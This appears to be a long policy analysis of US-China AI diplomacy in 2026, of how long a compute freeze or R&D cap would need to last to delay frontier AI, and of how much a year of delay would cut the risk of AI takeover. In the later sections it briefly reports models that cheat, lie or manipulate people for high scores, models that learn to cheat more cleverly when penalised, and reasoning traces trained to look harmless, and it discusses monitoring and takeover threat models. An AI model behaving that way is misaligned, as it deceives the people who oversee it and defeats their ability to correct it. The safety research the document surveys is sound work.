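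After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calling it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government's text limits training, chips or research.

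Even a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents requires difficult decisions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar tasks for the November talks: defining a major risk, deciding what each side must report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. It also called for consequences if a side failed to report. A compute regime would need most of the same rules and procedures, so a working incident channel would be useful practice.

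Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is therefore a very weak precedent for verified limits.

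On the same trip, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management. In the game's terms, he was describing a race that his country was winning and that carried a low risk of catastrophe. A leader who believes this has little reason to accept a limit. Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened its chip controls over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries.

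China's government speaks more warmly of international governance, but it has not offered to slow down either. Its foreign ministry said in May that the two countries should promote both the development and the governance of AI. Chinese experts opposed a slowdown more directly after Amodei and Sam Altman published essays on 30 November urging caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a forum in Hong Kong, quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports, as in civil aviation. Both men advise the government but do not speak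 for it, and both supported cooperation with the United States on safety. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself.

American specialists expect little progress soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but the game suggests it also makes him less likely to accept a limit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

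Channels for a more serious negotiation exist. Preparations were under way for another round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that the two militaries had held working meetings in November on crisis communication and avoiding accidents at sea, and that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time in 2026. American politics could also shift. Trump's party suffered setbacks in the November midterm elections, and at least one Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

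All this suggests that governments are unlikely to attempt a compute regime for now, but it is much weaker evidence about p, the chance that a regime would hold if they attempted one. The two governments would probably attempt one only after becoming more afraid of the race, perhaps because of a serious accident, and that fear would also make them less willing to cheat.

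## Could a compute limit delay frontier AI by a year?

States could probably delay frontier AI by a year if they agreed to limit training compute and kept to the agreement. The limit would have to last much longer than a year, because developers would keep finding better methods. At the average pace of past progress, a freeze on the size of training runs would take roughly two years to produce a one-year delay. At the pace Anthropic seems to have reached in 2026, it would take more than three. A limit that also covered research compute would produce the delay sooner.

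### How long a freeze would have to last

Capability depends on both compute and method, so researchers often multiply the two and call the result effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the FLOP, algorithmic efficiency triples, and so does effective compute, even if the developer buys no new chips. Anthropic has called such methods "compute multipliers" (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

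Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, which shows how much each factor contributes. The share due to algorithms is

ln 3 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.10 / 2.71 ≈ 41%

If an agreement freezes training compute and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, AI advances at 41% of its former pace. Each year of the freeze then delays it by 0.59 years, so a one-year delay takes 1/0.59, or about 1.7 years. In general,

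length of freeze for a one-year delay = 1 + ln(algorithmic growth) / ln(compute growth)

The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), which studied models from 2010 onwards. Using a fourfold rate instead lengthens the freeze only from 1.7 to 1.8 years. A bigger uncertainty is whether growth would have continued at that rate without an agreement. The world's stock of AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and the largest training runs cannot outgrow the stock forever. If training compute would have grown only 2.6-fold a year without a freeze, the freeze would prevent less progress and would have to last about 2.1 years.

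Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to threefold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from five to fourteen months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, the freeze would have to last 2.0 and 1.4 years respectively. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale and finds faster but broadly consistent rates. Sixfold a year is a reasonable middle value.

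The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, who warned that it might contain major mistakes. For models from 2023 to 2025, he found that the compute needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up know the goal is reachable and can train on the stronger model's answers. Developers at the frontier have neither advantage, so Scher's rates probably overstate how fast the best models would improve during a freeze.

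| Algorithmic progress per year | What the rate describes | Pace left during a freeze | Freeze needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 41% | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | Middle value of newer estimates | 53% | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | Catching up, low estimate | 63% | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | Catching up, high estimate | 72% | 3.5 years |

The catch-up rates do matter for a limit set below the frontier, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's treaty. To match GPT-6 Astra within that limit, a developer would need to make training roughly 400 times more efficient. That would take about five and a half years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or a year and a half if it improved 60-fold a year. The higher rates are less far-fetched here because the treaty would still let people use today's models, and developers could learn from them. The length of the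 delay would then depend mostly on the treaty's restrictions on research.

All these figures also leave out the gains from running a finished model for longer on each problem, so the true delay is probably somewhat shorter.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The freeze calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute. This is doubtful, because developers find better methods largely by running experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models. If an agreement also limited the compute used for experiments, algorithmic progress would slow and the delay would be longer.

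The size of the experiments may matter as well as their number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution to efficiency. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. The tested innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimated that untested ones contributed less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older type of network grows with the amount of training compute.

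A gain of less than 100-fold over eleven years is at most 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms improved that slowly during a freeze, the freeze would need to last only about 1.3 years to delay frontier AI by one year. But the study measured progress on small models, and a freeze at today's level would still allow runs of 10^26 FLOP, where developers can use every method that already works at that scale. They would miss only the methods that help in larger runs, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found. The finding therefore supports a low limit, such as MIRI's, more than it supports a freeze at the current frontier.

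*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI capability by how long the tasks a system can complete would take a human. In its model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and task length can grow only as steadily as compute does. With the slower compute growth that OpenAI projected, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. A complete freeze on compute would eventually stop progress, so each year of freeze would delay it by roughly a year. However, the model assumes that AI research cannot speed itself up without more hardware.

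Data from AI companies do not settle how well research labour can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this from four companies' records in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. In one version of the analysis, labour replaces compute easily. In the other, which allows for experiments becoming more expensive as frontier models grow, the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

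Under the second version, a limit on training runs alone might make algorithmic progress faster than it was before the freeze, and the 1.7 years would then be too short. If frontier models stop growing, the compute needed for each experiment to improve them stops rising. Companies could also run experiments on the chips they had reserved for bigger training runs.

Progress can also change pace when somebody discovers a new kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures of capability, compared with a steady trend since 2023. The best explanation seems to be reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models started from a higher level and have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning training starts from an existing model, so a limit on pretraining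 alone might not have prevented the acceleration.

### Automated AI research

The best recent evidence on how fast algorithms can improve comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's findings as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

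METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic using AI in its own research. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the figure might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9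 depending on the method. It drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were.

Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts predicted. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, so his findings do not directly contradict METR's. But they suggest that a doubling in the length of well-specified tasks AI can complete may be a smaller change in practice.

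If METR's figure is right and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a freeze would have to last much longer. Total progress would now be 1.9 × 2.71 = 5.15 a year on a natural-log scale. Training compute contributes ln 5, or 1.61, which leaves 3.54 for algorithms, a 34-fold gain a year. Under a freeze on training compute, AI would therefore still improve at 69% of its current pace, which is about 30% faster than its pace before October 2025.

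The rule for adjusting the freeze is simple. As long as the growth of training compute stays the same, the time needed for a one-year delay rises in proportion to the speed-up:

| Speed-up since 2025 | Freeze needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic) | 3.2 years |
| 3 times (high end of METR's overall range) | 5.0 years |

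These figures assume that researchers keep their experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why that matters with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both humans and AI agents. Under this formula, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labour to double its software progress through labour alone, but only twice as much if it also doubles its R&D compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for tests, and that in this case AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, the case for rules that restrict R&D compute is stronger.

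METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, because experiments are a separate use of chips. The explanation is plausible, but Tadepalli infers growth in R&D compute from an incentive. Anthropic could test it by publishing how much of its compute went to experiments before and after October 2025.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and her estimate gives labour a larger role. Since training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute has not sped up either, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the increase in labour may now be about 10 times.

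Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave a similar figure. They said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled as evidence against the strongest form of the bottleneck view, which holds that more research labour achieves little unless compute grows faster too. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow research later, and that algorithmic progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, in experiment compute or anything else, but said it was not confident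 about this.

Automating AI research weakens a limit on training runs, because algorithms improve faster, but strengthens a limit on all research compute, because the AI agents doing the research also need chips. Suppose a rule cuts a company's R&D compute to a quarter. If humans do all the research, the formula gives 0.25^0.45, so software progress continues at 54% of its former pace. If AI agents do all of it and their number falls in proportion to the number of chips, labor and compute both fall to a quarter, and progress slows to 25% of its former pace.

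### The estimate for a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities R&D at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster until it far exceeds human abilities.

A rough check supports the size of the estimate. In their example, the cap cuts capabilities R&D from 64% to 15% of a company's compute, a 4.3-fold reduction. If the company's R&D compute grows fivefold a year, the cut undoes

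ln(4.3) / ln(5) ≈ 0.9 years

of growth. If it grows only fourfold, the cut undoes slightly more than a year.

But 0.9 years of compute growth is not the same as 0.9 years of AI progress. If the cap reduced the size of training runs 4.3-fold and left algorithmic progress alone, the delay would be only 1.45/2.71, or 0.54 years, at the old pace of progress. The rest has to come from slower research, which builds up for as long as the cap lasts. In Greenblatt's formula, a 4.3-fold cut in compute slows software progress to 52% if it leaves research labour unchanged, and to 23% if research is fully automated. Combining both effects gives the following results:

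| Pace without a cap | Who does the research | Delay after one year of the cap | Time under the cap for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Humans | 0.73 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 times faster | Labour unaffected by the cap | 0.61 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 times faster | AI agents | 0.81 years | 1.4 years |

The cap therefore seems able to delay frontier AI by a year, though that delay would probably take more than a year to build up. This is compatible with Larsen and Dean's estimate, which is about the date of the intelligence explosion, not how long the cap must be in force.

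The table's estimates depend on the formula behind them, and several factors could make the delay longer or shorter. Slower progress would mean weaker AI researchers, which would slow progress further and lengthen the delay. But a company under the cap would have far more compute for serving customers, and it could spend the extra revenue on chips. The 15% of its compute available for research would then grow as well. If companies could also disguise their AI agents' research as work for customers, the cap would lose most of its advantage over a limit on training runs.

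### Late starts, evasion and unused chips

All the delay estimates so far assume a limit that starts on time, applies to everyone and leaves no stockpile of chips behind. To see what happens when these assumptions fail, suppose states plan a 1.7-year freeze on training compute, enough to delay frontier AI by one year at the old pace of progress.

The freeze may start late. If ratification takes three months longer than planned and the end date stays the same, the freeze lasts only 1.4 years and the delay falls to about 10 months. AI could also advance faster than usual in those three months, because companies that know a freeze is coming have a strong incentive to start their largest training runs before it begins. Chinese companies similarly stocked up on memory before the American limits of December 2024.

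Postponing an agreement for longer matters more if AI research is accelerating. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, offers a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which AI research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. If so, an agreement that took effect in 2028 would start when algorithms were already improving much faster than they do today. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt such extrapolations, but governments could not count on having several years to negotiate.

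Some developers may also evade the freeze. If the most successful violator keeps increasing its training compute by 50% a year, using hidden chips or several sites, it will advance the frontier, and the delay at the end of the freeze falls to between 7 and 8 months. A country outside the agreement would have the same effect if it were close behind.

Audit error could also weaken a 15% cap. If an error of 6 percentage points let a company use 21%, the cut would be about threefold and would undo 0.7 years of compute growth instead of 0.9.

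The largest loss of delay may come after the freeze ends, because of the compute overhang. Without the freeze, the largest training runs would have grown about tenfold in 1.4 years. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it grows almost fourfold in that time. A developer that devotes the same share of its chips to training as before can then train with almost four times as much compute, which recovers part of the missing tenfold growth. That leaves a delay of about four months. The violator's head start no longer matters, because ordinary developers now have more compute than the violator used.

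| Condition | Delay |
|---|---|
| Freeze of 1.7 years, as planned | 12 months |
| Starts three months late, same end date | 10 months |
| One violator increases training compute by half each year | 7 to 8 months |
| Developers use the chips that piled up | about 4 months |

The four-month delay is only an illustration. If the stock of chips quadrupled every year, as Gan assumes, the delay would be only six weeks. If progress without a freeze were 1.9 times as fast, the delay would shrink from four months to about two. Developers could also eliminate the delay by devoting a larger share of their chips to training.

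Developers would need time to catch up after the freeze, because a large training run takes months and they would have to learn how to train on a much larger cluster. For a while, AI would therefore remain less advanced than it would have been without the freeze. It would then improve unusually fast, which has its own dangers.

The 15% cap creates an overhang even if nobody buys another chip. As soon as the cap ends, a company can switch chips from customers back to research and reverse the whole 4.3-fold cut. Its only lasting loss is the algorithms it failed to discover in the meantime. In the first case in the table above, where humans do the research, a one-year delay would shrink to between five and six months.

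States could keep more of the delay by controlling how the limit ends. They might let training compute grow no more than fivefold a year after the freeze, so that developers could not make up the missing growth all at once. This would preserve the 7 to 8 months in the example, but the agreement would have to continue while unused chips made leaving it more tempting. Limiting chip production would prevent most of the overhang. With the same late start and the same violator, States would have to plan a freeze of about two and a half years to keep a full year of delay if they also stopped the chip stock from growing. They would have to plan for nearly four and a half years if chip stocks kept growing 2.6-fold a year and developers could use them all at the end.

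## How much would a year of delay reduce the risk?

Experts judge that a year of delay would reduce the risk by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. They disagree mainly about how dangerous a race would be and what people would do with the extra time. The only other evidence is some indirect findings about how fast safety work improves, because no experiment can compare outcomes with and without the delay.

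Reducing the risk here means lowering the total probability of a catastrophe. Suppose AI systems have a 20% chance of taking over in 2030, and a treaty moves the same 20% chance to 2031. Everyone gains a year, but the reduction in risk per year of delay (k in the formula for the net effect) is zero. A delay lowers the total probability only if people use the time to make AI safer, or at least to get better at noticing danger and stopping.

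### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels of effort that governments and companies might make:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety, while AI advances slowly and under control.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years and concentrates on safety during that time.
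- **Plan C:** the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands further research over to AI systems, perhaps with makeshift methods.
- **Plan D:** company leaders show little interest, and a small internal team uses limited compute to get what safety research it can out of the company's models.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the main task is to build political support for one.

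Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. The difference between Plans D and A is about 38 percentage points. Spread over ten years, that is about 3.8 points a year, which is within the Longterm Wiki's range of 2 to 4 points a year.

That average includes more than the effect of time, because the plans also differ in how many people work on safety, how well companies protect their models and how much risk their leaders accept. Neither Plan D nor Plan E involves a deliberate slowdown, yet Greenblatt's estimates for them differ by 30 points because under Plan D a few people are at least trying to prevent a takeover. A treaty that gave ten extra years to companies behaving as in Plan E would probably reduce the risk much less than Plan A would.

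Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about the best case. His 2026 estimates are about 19% for Plan A and still about 45% for Plan D. If the agreement again provides ten years, the average falls to 2.6 points a year.

### What the AI Futures Project's estimates imply

Greenblatt and five others also wrote the Plan A scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Eli Lifland, another of the six, compared this plan with the alternatives in a supplement. The figures below come from a summary in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Plan B has changed since 2025 and now means sabotaging China's AI programme.

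| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown with open research | about 6 years | 28% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 1.5 years | 55% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% |

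The takeoff is about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, and the risk is 15 percentage points lower. At that rate, a full year of delay would reduce the risk by 150 points, which is impossible, so most of the 15 points must come from what the company does differently. From Plan C+ to Plan A, the takeoff lengthens by four and a half years and the risk falls by 27 points, or 6 points a year.

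Plans A and D differ even more in safety effort than in the length of the takeoff. Under Plan D, safety researchers have 500,000 H100-equivalent-years of compute and do 200 researcher-years of work. Under Plan A, they have 100 billion H100-equivalent-years and do a million researcher-years. That is 200,000 times as much compute and 5,000 times as much labour, in a takeoff only six times as long. A one-year delay could provide only a small fraction of the safety work done under Plan A.

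The same figures give a rough value for a single year. Assume that every additional year removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard. In P = 1 − e^(−H), a fall from 75% to 28% means that H falls from 1.39 to 0.33. Over five additional years, each year multiplies the hazard by

(0.33 / 1.39)^(1/5) ≈ 0.75

The result depends on the starting risk:

| Risk without the delay | Risk after one more year | Reduction |
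|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 45% | 36% | 9 points |
| 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points |

These reductions are probably too high for an average year of delay, because the calculation attributes the effects of Plan A's other changes to the delay. The reductions are also per year of takeoff. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, so the reduction per calendar year would be even smaller.

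However, a well-timed year of delay could reduce the risk by more than an average year would. In the worked example by Lifland and colleagues, roughly a year of delay and a cap on each company's assessed risk together reduce the risk by 35 points, three and a half times the reduction in the table above. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates for the plans, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

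The six people who wrote the scenario disagree about how much a short slowdown would help, even though they know the same research. In the scenario's version of Plan C, the leading American company slows down for a few months. Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, put the risk of takeover under that plan at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%.

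Their estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30% under Plan A, and from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D. Greenblatt's estimates imply that moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk by about 26 percentage points, while Kokotajlo's imply a reduction of at least 60. These reductions differ mainly because Kokotajlo thinks the race is much more dangerous.

Greenblatt's figures also raise a problem for advocates of a treaty. His 20% for Plan C is almost the same as his 19% for Plan A, which would mean that a few careful months at one company achieve nearly as much as a long international slowdown. The comparison is shaky because the two estimates may rest on different assumptions about how well people carry out the plans. Still, a treaty adds less if the leading company would use its lead wisely without one.

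### Is one year enough?

Larsen and Dean do not expect the year gained by their 15% cap to be enough. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes by Greenblatt and Larsen, is similarly pessimistic. It calls a takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months and follows the recommended plan. A delay that isn't enough can still be worthwhile. Lowering the risk from 75% to 60% cuts it by a fifth, even though a takeover remains more likely than not.

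Paul Christiano is also very worried. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method essential to ChatGPT, and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In public lectures in November 2026, he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". He hopes the actual probability is much lower because developers will take more care, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

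Christiano did not estimate how much a year of delay would help. He said no quantitative model or set of comparable past events can settle whether the risk is 10%, 50% or 90%, so any number expresses a personal opinion. The difference between his two scenarios also includes everything else a realistic policy response might involve, not just delay.

In an interview that thezvi summarises, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He said the risk of losing control in that period was closer to 10% than to 1%. If he is right, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate might come too late to help.

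### Why some people expect little from a delay

Some critics doubt that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. They argue that engineers make a technology safer by deploying it and fixing what goes wrong, and that a pause interrupts this process. Some advocates of a pause guess that two well-timed years would cut the risk of takeover by a third or even a half, but neither side has measurements to support its estimate.

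The critics' argument is strongest against a ban on using AI, which few compute regimes propose. Most would let people keep using existing models, so companies would continue to find faults in them. But researchers would lose the chance to study more capable systems, whose faults may be different. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project accepts part of this argument. It prefers Plan A to an indefinite halt partly because alignment researchers have less to work with while capabilities are frozen. If a halt collapses, the race restarts with less safety progress than Plan A would have produced.

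But a contribution to the debate over *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that humanity is in trouble as long as the most complex AI systems remain more complex than the ones researchers understand. A gradual slowdown may never close that gap, so on this view development should stop until understanding catches up, then take another step. The value of a year of delay therefore depends partly on whether safety researchers need newer models or more time with the current ones.

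Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, concludes that takeover is probably less likely if AI research becomes fully automated later, because more people and money will have gone into safety, society will know more about subjects such as alignment and cybersecurity, and the takeoff will probably be slower. A slower takeoff makes it easier to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

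Only the first two reasons clearly apply to a delay that states impose. Forethought expects slower takeoffs on longer timelines partly because both would result if AI were harder to improve, but a treaty does not make AI harder to improve. If the treaty leaves chips unused, progress may even be unusually fast once the limit ends.

Forethought also raises the possibility that today's type of AI is unusually safe. Current models learn from human writing, so they have a detailed understanding of human values before developers try to make them act on those values. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. A long delay would give researchers more time to replace today's methods with less safe ones, but this is a weak objection to a one-year delay.

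### What the year would have to achieve

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three factors in developing advanced AI safely: progress on safety itself, the ability to evaluate risk, and restraint in building more capable systems. A compute limit provides only restraint. Delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings, as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026), but someone still has to do that work.

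Developers would need reliable alignment methods and evidence that they work. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial.

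Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up this work. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This is encouraging because AI researchers can work in large numbers, given enough compute. But mitigating a failure that somebody has already identified is easier than finding one that a capable model is hiding. We also can't tell from this study whether the same mitigations would work in a much more capable system, or how many of them it would take to lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point.

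In the Plan A scenario, alignment becomes a science only in 2038, nine years after the agreement, even with a million researcher-years of effort. People begin to trust AI systems in 2039. The scenario is a recommendation and does not derive these dates from data. But anyone who finds them plausible should not expect a single year of delay to solve alignment.

Some improvements need hardly any new research. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score in 2026 to Anthropic, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already used somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Anthropic has also acknowledged accidentally training models on the reasoning traces that researchers read to detect misbehaviour, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. A year might be enough to correct such lapses. However, the ratings measure companies' practices,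 and nobody knows how much closing the 24-point gap would reduce takeover risk.

**Security against theft.** A company that builds a dangerous model and then pauses must also keep others from stealing it. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that such a model, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Whoever obtained them could continue development while the more careful company waited. thezvi thinks a model cannot be protected from a hostile state once it runs on the major cloud services across a large share of the world's chips. A model that stays inside the company is somewhat easier to protect. Better security therefore makes a delay more valuable, and companies need it before they build the model.

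**Evaluation.** Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice in time if they were losing control during a rapid acceleration. Better tests would help them decide when to stop and when it was safe to continue. Without such tests, a government might end a pause on schedule even though the danger was unchanged, or prolong it after researchers had solved the main problems.

Governments would need inspectors, secure ways to share evidence, and people with the authority to stop a project. Recruiting and training these people takes time. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supports much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that pace, another year would bring only a modest increase in staff and money. AI might help with the technical work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests using it to design verification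 equipment and search for secret projects. But legislatures and rival governments would still have to agree on what to do with the results.

### Why a later year may be worth more

The alignment roadmap recommends that a company save most of its lead until AI can do nearly all AI research, including safety research. The company would then stop improving its models' general capabilities and use them to work on alignment, improving only the skills this work requires. Once it had good reason to trust the models, it would let them develop their successors, a step the roadmap calls a handoff. It would keep part of its lead in reserve so that the models would not have to rush after the handoff.

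The argument for waiting is that the same year then contains much more safety research. Greenblatt's formula for software progress can illustrate the difference, if safety research responds to labour and compute in the same way as capabilities research. Suppose AI has increased research labour tenfold and the compute for safety experiments has not changed. Safety research then proceeds

10^0.55 ≈ 3.5

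times as fast as before. Researchers can also study the kind of model that might actually be dangerous, whereas in an earlier year they would have to guess what its faults would be.

This argument assumes that a company can get to that stage safely. If people lose control of their models earlier, a company that is still saving its lead will never get to use it. The roadmap accepts some of this risk to have more time just before the handoff, but it suggests stopping earlier if control methods do not work well enough or if the company has an unusually large lead.

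Poor security can also strengthen the case for an early slowdown, because Chinese developers who rely on leaked American models and methods would slow down too. The roadmap describes such a slowdown as "basically free". American companies could then move at the pace China would reach on its own, which would give them more time throughout the takeoff.

The most serious objection to waiting is that nobody may recognise the right moment. The roadmap proposes stopping when models are capable enough that a handoff would be possible if they were also trustworthy. Whether they are capable enough depends partly on skills that are hard to test, such as conceptual research whose results people can't easily check. If models are much worse at this than at programming, they could speed up capabilities research enormously before they could take over safety research. The roadmap tentatively predicts that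 companies will go past the appropriate stopping points and end up making a handoff without deciding to.

Recent measurements support the objection. The roadmap puts the start of serious danger from deceptive models at about the point where AI triples research labour. Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold increase suggests that Anthropic has already passed that point. But METR's estimates of the overall speed-up at Anthropic vary widely with the method. If specialists working inside the company cannot settle how fast research is going now, an international council is unlikely to identify the best month to stop.

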